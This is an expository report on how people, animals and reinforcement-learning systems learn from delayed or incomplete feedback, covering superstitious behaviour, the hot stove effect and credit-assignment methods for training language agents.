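Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, removed the other players. Thirteen MIT students each managed a factory's production, trying to keep inventory near a target while sales drifted at random. Nine completed all thirteen trials. In most trials, production also raised or lowered sales by 0.3 or 0.6 units for each unit produced, either immediately or after a delay of two or four rounds. Diehl told participants the conditions before each trial.

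A participant's score was the lowest achievable cost divided by the actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. Scores averaged 0.70 without a side effect, 0.61 with a moderate one and 0.48 with a strong one. The length of the delay made no detectable difference. Participants improved with practice. Their costs were within 50% of the optimum in 41% of trials, but more than a hundred times the optimum in four trials.

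Nine people are too few to rule out an effect of delay. Diehl also delayed only the side effect, whereas the beer game delays the goods that the player ordered. Ozgun and Barlas varied several kinds of complexity in another inventory game and found that only delay made scores worse than in the simple version, and longer delays made them worse still. In a fuller version of the production experiment, reported in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), performance got worse as delays and side effects increased. In the harder conditions, participants often did worse than if they had left production alone.

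Some researchers object that people fail at the beer game because they usually play it only once. Diehl's practice effect partly supports this objection. But when people repeatedly managed a simulated new product in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1993), their average performance improved, but experience did not reduce the harm done by complex feedback.

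Simulations suggest why practice may have limited value. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) programmed four learning methods of varying sophistication to divide resources between activities. All four reliably found the best division when given the correct delay between decisions and results. With the wrong delay, they learned much more slowly, and often kept shifting between divisions or settled on a worse one. A learner who thinks results take one week when they take four will keep crediting the wrong decisions, however many results come in.

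Showing people their pending orders may not be enough to prevent ordering errors. Beer game players already kept a written record of every order they placed. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an earlier experiment in which one person made the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with the flow of orders displayed on the screen. Participants had full information and no time limit, but they still produced large cycles and failed to allow for investments they had already ordered. When other researchers let beer game players see stocks along the whole chain, this mainly helped players near the factory end, and ordering errors persisted.

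Explanations of the task may be more useful than additional records. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, a 1993 experiment, people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback did best, followed by those who received guidance in advance. In the beer game, cognitive feedback might be a screen that subtracts pending orders from the shortage. The player in the table would then see in week 2 that pending orders already covered the shortage.

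### Outcomes only for the people hired

An employer can't find out how the applicants she rejected would have performed, however long she waits. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth examined what people learn when their own decisions determine which outcomes they see, and showed that someone with little or no ability to judge applicants can still see mostly good results. If most applicants would do well, most of the people hired will do well, however the employer chose them. What happens to them after they are hired can improve the results further.

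Suppose an employer has 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the best handwriting, which has nothing to do with the job. Without a mentor, 60% of the hired applicants and 60% of the rejected ones would do well. The employer gives everyone it hires an excellent mentor, which raises their success rate to 80%.

| | Applicants | Would do well without a mentor | Would do well with a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
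| Good handwriting (hired) | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Poor handwriting (rejected) | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The employer sees only one of these four results, the 80 successes among the people she hired and mentored. She may reasonably conclude that she has a good eye for handwriting. If she tracks down the rejected applicants, who found similar jobs without mentors, she will learn that only 60 of them did well. This comparison will make the handwriting test look even better, because the people she hired had mentors and the people she rejected did not.

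If she drew names from a hat instead, about 80 of her next 100 hires would still do well. The handwriting test is a superstition in the sense used here, because success has reinforced it even though it doesn't contribute to that success. Hiring another thousand people with the test would give her about 800 more successes to remember, and probably more confidence in it.

Missing outcomes can also make a good test look bad. If a firm hires only people with very high scores, the differences between their scores may be too small to predict much. The firm might then abandon a test that was good at screening out weak applicants.

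Sometimes people create the treatment effect themselves. Einhorn and Hogarth later described a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. They tip well, perhaps because of the service. The waiter could test this by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. But if his predictions are right, he will lose tips by doing this.

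### The hot stove effect

People also lose information when they give up on an option that began badly. Jerker Denrell and James March named this problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction: The Hot Stove Effect* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

For example, a manager usually recruits from a college whose graduates do well 60% of the time. She tries a new college by hiring two people, and will keep using it only if both do well. If the new college's graduates do well 70% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. She therefore has a 51% chance of dropping the better college, and if she does, she won't discover the error because she never hires from it again.

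The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If graduates of the new college do well only 50% of the time, there is a 25% chance that the first two both succeed and she keeps recruiting there. Later hires will then bring the average down, and she can change her mind. After early failures, she stops recruiting there and sees no more results that could correct her.

Denrell and March showed that this asymmetry biases learners against new and risky options, even if they don't dislike risk. An option with variable results is more likely to produce an early failure bad enough to make people avoid it. Learners who respond quickly to results can be more biased than slow ones, because they give up sooner. A larger sample would reduce the bias, but a manager who avoids an option gets no more results from it.

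An investigator would also have trouble finding this error by removing one behaviour at a time, because the problem is a missing behaviour. A test that could find it would have to make the manager try the new college again.

### Collecting the missing outcomes

A medical school in Houston saw how applicants it had initially rejected performed, which employers usually can't do. In 1979, after the school had chosen its class, the Texas legislature required it to enlarge the class, so it admitted 50 more students from among applicants it had interviewed and rejected. *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (DeVaul et al., 1987) found no meaningful difference in performance or dropout rate between these students and those initially accepted. Both groups had the same training, so the comparison avoids the mentoring problem. It doesn't show that selection in general was useless,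 since the 50 had been good enough to get an interview.

An employer could do this deliberately by hiring a random share of the people who fail her test and giving them the same mentors. If the handwriting test is worthless, about eight in ten of these extra hires should do well. If the test is valuable, the figure might be only six in ten. Ten hires could easily be too few to detect that difference, though a hundred would probably be enough. To counter the hot stove effect, she could decide in advance to hire ten people from any new college before judging it, or return to rejected colleges every few years. Both policies use some jobs to gain information. In surgery or aviation, deliberately trying a doubtful option could cause unacceptable harm.

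In a simulation, nobody has to suffer the bad outcomes. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Emre Soyer (2011) let people experience many simulated results of probability problems, one after another, and these people gave much more accurate answers than when they had only a description to work from. A simulator can also show the results of options that a person would normally avoid. But it needs a correct model of the situation, and nobody can accurately simulate rejected applicants without knowing how such people perform.

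### When experience builds skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had studied confident experts who predicted poorly, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if the environment has reasonably stable relationships between cues and later events or the results of actions, and if they have enough chance to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign of skill.

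These conditions do not require certainty. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that poker is full of chance but still has regularities that a player can learn. One inventory problem comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. A newspaper seller must decide how many papers to buy before knowing demand. Each day's result arrives soon after the order, and no backlog carries over to confuse the next one. People tend to order too close to average demand, even when profits and losses favour a larger or smaller order. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes research by the economist Cary Deck, whose paper reports that experience minimises this error.

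The beer game has stable relationships too, but feedback is slow and mixes the effects of many decisions. More rounds would probably help a player who suspected that pending orders were causing the trouble and tracked them, but would help less if the player spent them trying to forecast customer demand. More hiring would not show that the handwriting test is useless, and more years of recruiting at the familiar college would not show that the other college is better, because the employer never sees the outcomes needed to learn either.

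Experience can even hurt performance. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) compared managers with members of the general public. The managers were more confident in their existing beliefs, and they did worse than the public when the task didn't fit those beliefs.

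## Superstition in pigeons, people and game-playing networks

The employer who hired by handwriting grew more confident because success kept following a choice that hadn't caused it. The best-known laboratory example of this is B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner put each hungry pigeon in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

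Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting how often each occurred. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the last made brushing movements toward the floor. None of the birds had noticeably done these things before the feedings began.

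Skinner thought the cause was usually obvious. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it tends to do it again. The next feeding is then more likely to come while the bird is repeating the action, which strengthens the habit further. The effect should be weaker when feedings are far apart, because the bird does more things in between that go unrewarded.

A habit could last long after the food stopped. One bird, which got food once a minute, hopped from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before almost stopping. It started hopping again when the food came back. But when Skinner stopped and restarted the food a second time, the bird walked around the cage instead, and the hop never returned. We would expect this if habits form by chance.

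### Whether the food created the habits

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the work with much more detailed records. Four of their six pigeons got food on a timer, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds in the other. An observer recorded when each bird showed any of 16 kinds of behaviour. The birds had between 72 and 137 daily sessions, with 64 feedings in each.

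Just after eating, when no more food was due, the birds did various things, such as turning, flapping their wings or pecking the floor. As the next feeding approached, all four eventually pecked the wall around the hopper. Their rate of pecking followed the chances of food quite closely. On the irregular schedule, no gaps between feedings lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, and two birds pecked slightly less during that stretch.

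The early sessions are the hardest to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. Three of the four birds at first spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, so they were usually doing this when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have made it a lasting habit, but they abruptly stopped and began pecking the wall. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions and had not pecked in any session before that.

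Pigeons peck when they eat. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the time since the last meal had become a signal for food, and that this signal triggered feeding behaviour, as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They accepted that this couldn't explain every case, and suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were the activities that follow a meal, which can be more striking than the pecking but rarely coincide with food.

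Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested more directly whether coincidences mattered. After eating, their pigeons often walked away from the hopper, then came back to step from side to side, bob their heads and bump their breasts against the wall beside it. Most didn't peck the wall, and the birds behaved almost identically. In one experiment, the researchers first trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, so those habits were initially more likely to coincide with food. The trained habits soon faded anyway, and the usual stepping and bobbing replaced them.

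In another experiment, they cancelled the food whenever a bird stayed close to the hopper. All four birds still started stepping and bobbing there, and one continued despite losing food. The other three did this less, so reward had some influence. But they switched mainly to standing to one side or circling, which other pigeons had already done when food came regardless of what they did.

Researchers disagree about whether reward created these habits from whatever the birds happened to be doing or brought out feeding behaviour that pigeons already had. Watching one bird can't settle this, because both explanations predict repetitive behaviour that doesn't produce food. If chance created the habits, they should differ between birds, depend on early coincidences, and disappear when they cancel food. Later experiments mostly contradicted all three predictions.

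Skinner stood by his account in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that his 1948 paper contained only one quantitative record. Their review found little evidence for accidental reinforcement in pigeons or people. For example, when researchers trained pigeons to peck for food and then supplied the food whether or not they pecked, the pecking often fell to almost nothing.

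This report defines a superstition as a useless behaviour that training reinforced. Much of what the pigeons did probably doesn't qualify. Needless behaviour in language models may not qualify either, because the models have many habits before reward training begins.

### People who never stop acting

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 students one at a time in a booth with three levers and a points counter. The counter went up on a timer, at fixed or variable intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, and each point came with a red lamp and a buzzer. Ono didn't ask the students to do anything in particular.

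Three of the 20 participants developed persistent superstitions. One made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, one touched many things in the booth, and one responded in a biased way to coloured signals that had no consistent relation to the points. Most of the others showed no consistent pattern. Even the three cases are hard to interpret because people can invent a rule and then follow it, a problem Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise for human experiments in general.

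People take useless actions much more often when they are trying to get an outcome than when they are testing whether they control it. Matute (1996), in *Illusion of Control*, gave people outcomes that didn't depend on their actions. She told some to obtain the outcome and others to behave like scientists and find out how much control they had. Those trying to obtain it acted at almost every opportunity and came to believe strongly that they controlled it. The others acted about half the time and judged their control accurately.

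To see why the first group couldn't find out the truth, suppose a doctor has a useless drug for a headache that goes away in 80% of patients anyway. The drug's apparent effect is the recovery rate with it minus the recovery rate without it:

Δp = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

The correct value is zero. The table shows what three doctors would typically see.

| | Treated patients who recover | Untreated patients who recover |
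|---|---|---|
| Treats 50 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Treats 95 of 100 | 76 of 95 | 4 of 5 |
| Treats all 100 | 80 of 100 | none to observe |

The first doctor has a good chance of noticing that the drug does nothing. The second has only five untreated patients, and there is about a one in four chance that three or fewer recover, which would make the drug look effective. The third can't calculate the second half of the formula. Treating more patients wouldn't help, because none of them would show what happens without the drug. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, where the missing evidence is about the option a person has stopped trying.

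According to *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015), people make this worse by paying special attention to cases where the action and the good result occur together. The second doctor in the table has 76 such cases and the first has 40, although the drug is equally useless for both.

In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, participants decided which fictitious patients should get a medicine that made no difference. The correct rating of its effect was zero, but people without a gambling problem rated it 57 on average and gamblers rated it 71. Participants who treated a larger share of patients tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation alone doesn't establish that treating more patients raised the ratings, since people who believe in a medicine will also use it more.

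Experiments that controlled how often people saw the drug used are more convincing. Matute and colleagues describe one in which some participants chose whom to treat and others only watched the same sequence of choices and results. Both groups had similar illusions. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants a small supply of the drug and others a large one. The size of the supply affected people's judgments more than whether they were treating patients or watching.

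A simple learning program can make the same mistake for a while. Matute and colleagues simulated the Rescorla–Wagner model, which adjusts the strength of associations to reduce prediction errors. When the useless cause and the outcome were each present on 80% of trials, the model at first associated them strongly and took many trials to unlearn the association. If the cause were present on every trial, the model would never unlearn it, because the cause and the background would always appear together.

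GRPO has a similar limitation. If every attempt in a group renames a variable, the advantages attached to the renaming add up to zero, so training does not discourage it.

Even so, constantly pressing a button can be reasonable for a person who only wants the outcome, if pressing might help and has no downside. It also may not be a superstition in the strict sense, because Matute's instructions gave people a reason to act before any outcome had rewarded them. But in another experiment from the same group, participants gave a useless drug less often when it had side effects, and they developed weaker illusions that it worked.

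*Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality* (Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute, 2023) describes a simple remedy. When people are told to act on about half the trials, their judgments tend to be less biased. But if the action does work, they give up some good results to find that out.

### Networks playing deceptive games

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, looked for such mistakes in neural networks that learn to play video games. They used what they call deceptive games, whose rewards lead a learner away from the best strategy. They trained the networks with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which reinforces actions that do better than a learned prediction of the score. For each game, they trained five agents from different random starting points on five million frames, then watched videos of them playing.

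They also tested six planning programs, which don't need training because they can simulate the results of possible moves. These programs had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move, so the comparison is uneven, but it gives an idea of what scores were possible.

| Game | Trained agents' average | Best planning program's average |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
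| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Flower | 229 | 605 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 |
| Invest | 70 | 190 |

In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a path with a few coins nearby and a path with more coins farther away, and can't switch after entering one. The agents found the better path on the two small levels but took the nearby coins on the third and largest level.

In Flower, seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to ten points. Early in training, the agents collected slowly, so the flowers had time to grow. As the agents learned an efficient route, they began picking the flowers too soon, and their scores fell. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point, but a tenth kills the player and deducts 20 points. A waiter drops mints at random and can trap the player, so even a good strategy sometimes fails. The agents were still learning when training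 ended.

The paper's title comes from the game Invest. The player collects a few coins and can hand points to three bankers, who disappear and later return with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game's clock, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. Untrained agents bumped into all three by accident and scored fairly well. But investing immediately loses points, so the agents learned to avoid the blue banker, then the red and finally the green. Later they rediscovered the green banker.

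All five agents developed the same odd routine. They invested with the green banker, ran to a corner on the far right of the board and waited. When the banker came back, they ran over to reinvest and returned to their corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Standing beside the banker would have let them reinvest sooner.

Bontrager and colleagues assume that an agent wandered off after investing and happened to be in that spot when the points arrived. They called the habit a superstition, like that of Skinner's pigeons, because the agents acted as if the payout depended on touching a particular place. The agents had no feeding instincts that the reward could trigger, so they may be a better example of Skinner's mechanism than the pigeons were.

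But the choice of corner was only partly accidental. The walk there took about as long as the green banker's investment, so reaching the corner was a good sign that the points were about to come. The trip may have helped the agents learn that investing earns points, by giving them something to connect with the delayed reward. This would explain why all five went to the far right, though the choice between top and bottom looks like pure luck.

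The two-question test is easy to apply here in one respect, because the game's score is both the measured reward and the intended outcome. Investing counts as competence because the score would fall without it. The trip to the corner counts as a mildly harmful superstition because an agent that skipped it and still reinvested promptly would score slightly more. This conclusion comes from the rules of the game, since Bontrager and colleagues didn't report blocking the trip in a trained agent. If someone did block it, the score could drop because an agent that had always waited in the corner might not have learned how to act beside the banker. A fairer test would let the agent train for a while with the corner blocked.

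The agents' neglect of the red banker is a different kind of failure. He earns 8 points in 60 ticks, twice the green banker's rate, but an agent has to accept a larger loss and a longer wait to discover this. The agents had stopped at a local optimum, a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different one would be better. Collecting the nearby coins in DeceptiCoins is another local optimum. The coins earn real points, so an agent that only stopped collecting them would score less. It would have to take the other path to score more.

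Flower also fits this description better than superstition. Picking flowers earns points, but the agents picked them too early. Leaving one flower a little longer gives up points now, and the large gain comes only from a much more patient routine. In WaferThinMints, the agents hadn't settled on a strategy, so their low score may partly reflect too little training.

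## One final reward for a long sequence of actions

The agents that played Invest had to connect a payout with a choice they made 30 ticks earlier. A language agent may take thousands of actions before its only reward, and we can calculate with simple arithmetic how many attempts it takes to find which actions affected that reward.

### One useful choice among a hundred

Suppose an agent makes 100 independent yes-or-no choices and then passes or fails. At first it says yes half the time on each. Only one choice affects the result. Saying yes on that choice gives a 60% chance of passing and saying no gives a 40% chance, so the agent at first passes half its attempts. A pass earns a reward of 1, a fail earns 0, and the baseline is 0.5.

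The advantage is therefore +0.5 after a pass and −0.5 after a fail, and all 100 choices get the same one. Suppose also that a separate adjustable number controls each choice, and that raising it makes yes more likely. The ∇ log π term in the update is then +0.5 if the agent said yes and −0.5 if it said no. Multiplying the two gives the push that one attempt applies to one choice:

push = (reward − 0.5) × (choice − 0.5)

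Here choice is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The push is +0.25, towards yes, if the agent said yes and passed or said no and failed. Otherwise it is −0.25, towards no.

For the decisive choice, the push is +0.25 60% of the time and −0.25 otherwise, so it averages 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. For an irrelevant choice, the two are equally likely, so the average is zero. Training therefore pushes in the right direction on average, but the push on any choice has a standard deviation of about 0.25, five times the average push on the decisive choice.

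Averaging over more attempts reduces the luck in proportion to the square root of their number.

| Attempts | Average push expected on the decisive choice | Typical luck in an irrelevant choice's average push | Irrelevant choices expected to get more than 0.05 in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.088 | 72 of 99 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 3 or 4 of 99 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.006 | none |

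Luck also affects the decisive choice. In a batch of eight attempts, its average push has a 17% chance of favouring "no", and its pushes have a 23% chance of cancelling out exactly. On average, about 30 of the irrelevant choices get a stronger push than the decisive one in the same batch, and about 30 more tie with it. After 1,600 attempts, the decisive choice stands out clearly because its expected push is eight times the typical push from luck. The largest push on any of the 99 irrelevant choices is usually only about 0.017.

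Adding irrelevant choices makes little difference. With 1,000 of them, the largest average push that any received by chance would be about 0.021 after 1,600 attempts. The size of each useful choice's effect on the result matters much more. If 100 choices each changed the chance of passing by one percentage point, the average push on each would be 0.0025, and they would need 640,000 attempts to stand out as clearly. Long projects may often involve many decisions that each help a little.

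### How early luck can last

The errors average out with enough data, but Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this may take a very long time. They compare the problem to working out whether a baseball player won because of practice, breakfast or lucky socks.

In practice, developers update the model after each batch instead of waiting for 1,600 attempts, and the updated model produces the next batch. This can cause the hot stove effect again. Suppose early luck reduces the chance of yes on the decisive choice to 5%. The average push is 0.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of yes, so it falls from 0.05 to just under 0.01. There is also a 66% chance that the next eight attempts contain no yes, in which case they provide no evidence about what yes would have done.

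Suppose a choice has no effect on the reward, but random updates early in training lead the model to choose "yes" 90% of the time. Later updates to that choice still average zero, so they don't tend to bring it back to 50%. A model can therefore keep a superstition from early training even though its updates are correct on average.

The update rule partly determines whether a model recovers from bad luck on a choice that matters. *Beyond variance reduction*, a 2020 paper on baselines, analyses a choice between one option that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. With a baseline of −1, both options have a positive advantage, so training reinforces whichever one the model tries. Under natural policy gradient, an update rule that keeps taking large steps even when the model chooses one option almost every time, some runs settle permanently on the option with no reward.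 A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because trying the worse option then makes the model less likely to choose it again.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines a committal rate, which measures how quickly the probability of the other options would shrink if the model kept drawing the same one. Under the ordinary policy gradient, it shrinks roughly as 1/t after t draws. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the model keeps trying the alternatives and almost surely reaches the best one. Under natural policy gradient, the probability shrinks so fast that the model may never try the better option again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting a value estimate can restore convergence to the best policy, and suggests that this effect may matter more than the reduction in variance. These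 guarantees apply to unlimited training, so a model could still spend an entire real training run on the wrong option.

### Ways to credit individual steps

A critic is a model that predicts the final reward from the situation so far. Each action's credit is the change in that prediction from before the action to after it. In the example, a perfect critic would predict 0.5 until the decisive choice, then 0.6 after a yes or 0.4 after a no. Multiplying the credit of +0.1 or −0.1 by the +0.5 or −0.5 for the choice itself gives a push of 0.05 on every attempt, while the irrelevant choices would get zero. The critic would remove all the luck, but it would first have to learn the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 from the same noisy results.

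*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well critics rank possible next actions in simulated household and shopping tasks. The critics were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method. To find out which actions were better, the researchers tried several from the same point in a task and ran each to the end several times. The critics' rankings were worse for actions further from the end of the task, and close to chance for the earliest ones. A critic can predict results fairly well overall and still miss the small differences between actions that training needs.

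As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added a separate prediction of whether the agent would complete the task and gave it more weight when it had recently been accurate. This improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

Return redistribution spreads the final reward over the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on completed attempts to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of situations and actions. Each step then gets the change in this prediction as its reward. With a perfect predictor, the decisive choice in the 100-choice example would get its credit as soon as the agent made it.

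One example is a person who repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether a particular brand is profitable. Delivery costs vary with the weather, which hides differences between brands. If a network learns from past deliveries how the weather affects costs, it can account for that effect, and the seller needs fewer sales to judge the brand.

Because the redistributed rewards for an attempt add up to its original reward, the best policy stays the same even if the network assigns credit badly, which mainly slows learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning, which passes value estimates back step by step, can need exponentially more updates as the delay grows. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER was exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed rewards.

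The network must still identify the actions that caused the result, but it can predict the result without doing so. If the agent picks up a key early and still has it at the end, the network can predict success from the final inventory and give no credit to picking up the key. With too little data, such as eight attempts and 100 choices, a network could also fit every result perfectly using irrelevant choices. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later variants, including one that gives every step an equal share of the reward.

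Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates how likely an action was, given what happened later. If the agent in the example passes, the probability that it said yes on the decisive choice rises from 50% to 60%, while the probability for an irrelevant choice stays at 50%. The method changes only the actions whose probability differs in hindsight, so a perfect version would leave irrelevant choices unchanged.

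A model has to learn these hindsight probabilities too. Alipov and colleagues' straightforward version with neural networks made almost no progress on Atari games. The hindsight model learned too slowly, and when rewards were negative, its errors could make the agent repeat a single action. A modified version beat A2C, the method used in the Invest experiment, on many games where credit assignment was difficult and the networks could estimate hindsight probabilities accurately.

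*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) applied the idea to language agents. After an attempt, the model that produced it calculates how likely each of its actions was, both with and without information about how the attempt ended. Actions that look more likely in hindsight get more weight. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 96.35% of household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, 5.47 percentage points more than the published result for Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring relevance, not causal contribution. An action can look more likely in hindsight only because it fits the story of a successful attempt.

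Finally, a trainer can judge the steps directly. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback on math word problems in 2022. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people check every reasoning step in a set of solutions and trained a verifier to predict their judgments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this verifier improved math performance by about 8% compared with one trained on final answers. Step labels require a lot of human work and help only if the graders can recognise a useful step. A reward for a particular kind of step, such as a necessary tool call, depends on the same judgment.

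### When a final reward is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain conditions, learning from step rewards has only a limited advantage over learning from total rewards. They considered a learner with a fixed collection of past attempts, each labeled only with its total reward. Their method searches a set of candidate rules for one that gives every step a reward, so that the step rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its total. It then uses that rule to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the data to a learning method that requires them.

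The extra error is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log M / N)

where H is the horizon, N is the number of attempts, M is the number of candidate rules and C measures coverage. (The formula leaves out a term for the desired level of confidence.) If the horizon doubles, eight times as many attempts keep this bound the same. That is expensive, but much better than exponential growth.

Coverage is how much more often a new policy would take some action in some situation than the old attempts did. In the 100-choice example, a policy that always says yes does so twice as often at each choice as the random attempts did, so C is 2. Jia and colleagues proved that covering the individual steps is enough. The usual fear was that the data had to cover whole sequences, which would be hopeless here because random attempts would produce 100 yeses in a row only once in about 10^30 tries.

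"Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?" concludes that any performance gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the training methods, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. But the proof assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct and that the past attempts cover the actions a good policy would take, so the result doesn't apply to a model that has never tried the right approach.

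Jia and colleagues also examined which quantities can safely serve as step rewards. An action's advantage is how much it improves the expected result compared with what the policy would usually do. Using the advantage as the reward works for any policy, but using the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy. An agent rewarded for expected results is rewarded again at every later step for a promising position it has already reached, whereas an agent rewarded for advantage is rewarded only for the improvement.

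Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same question for learners that gather their own experience. If a single mix of situations and actions can adequately cover what every possible policy would do, the number of attempts needed grows with the cube of the horizon. Rewarding each step would reduce this by only about a factor of the horizon. The method has to learn the step rewards and the expected results together, because if it settled on the step rewards first, it could get stuck trying actions that never revealed the errors in them.

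The same paper describes a problem with only two actions, in which the learner knows how its actions change the situation but not the reward, which depends on d unknown numbers. About d² attempts are enough for any fixed level of accuracy if the learner sees a reward for each action, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total. Chen and colleagues showed that learning from the total is as hard as a known problem in which the learner gets no useful signal until it guesses close to a hidden direction. The number of possible directions grows exponentially with d, so most guesses give the learner almost no information.

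The harm from a delay, long or short, therefore depends on whether the totals from different attempts let the learner work out what each step contributed. These theorems describe what the best method could learn from the data. GRPO doesn't fit step rewards or plan its exploration in this way, and the general method that Chen and colleagues analysed requires an optimisation that is hard to do in practice.

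### Agents that stop responding to the task

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on several games and a shopping website. Most tasks allowed up to five turns and ten actions. In Bandit, the model chose once between two options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban it pushed boxes onto targets, and in Frozen Lake it crossed a slippery grid. The researchers compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic.

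Performance in the games often improved at first and then collapsed. On Bandit, the model's reasoning was varied early in training but later repeated nearly the same phrases. Wang and colleagues called this the Echo Trap. A warning sign often appeared well before the collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the rewards for different attempts at the same task became much more alike at step 40, when performance was near its best, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

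PPO trained longer than GRPO before collapsing on Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. The researchers suspect that Frozen Lake's random slips made it hard for PPO's critic to predict the result. On the shopping site, both methods improved without collapsing.

The models also reasoned less over time. On Sokoban, the average reasoning before each move shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. This may not have hurt performance, because models trained without any reasoning succeeded about as often on that game (20.7%) as models trained with it (21.5%). On Bandit, however, models scored 100% with reasoning and 81% without it. Some of the remaining reasoning described situations that didn't match the game, yet the model still earned high rewards. The final reward from a single attempt doesn't show whether the model reasoned soundly or made a lucky guess.

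Wang and colleagues had some success against collapse by training only on tasks where the model's results varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, dropping the least varied quarter of the attempts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping half prevented it.

Dropping uninformative attempts helps, even though a group with identical rewards gives GRPO no advantages and so should do nothing. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) offers an explanation. Developers often add two other terms to the training objective, one that keeps the model close to its starting version and one that keeps its outputs varied. These terms still change the model when the reward provides no direction. Because they don't depend on the task, over many updates they can erase differences between the model's responses to different tasks.

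The result is template collapse. The model's reasoning still varies between attempts at the same task, so the usual measure of diversity looks normal, but the reasoning no longer depends much on the task. To detect this, Wang and colleagues took each piece of reasoning and checked which task in the batch made it most likely. With 64 tasks, this check would pick the right task only 1.6% of the time if the model ignored the task. This kind of measure fell well before success rates did. Across training runs, a related measure correlated with success at 0.39, while the usual diversity measures had slightly negative correlations.

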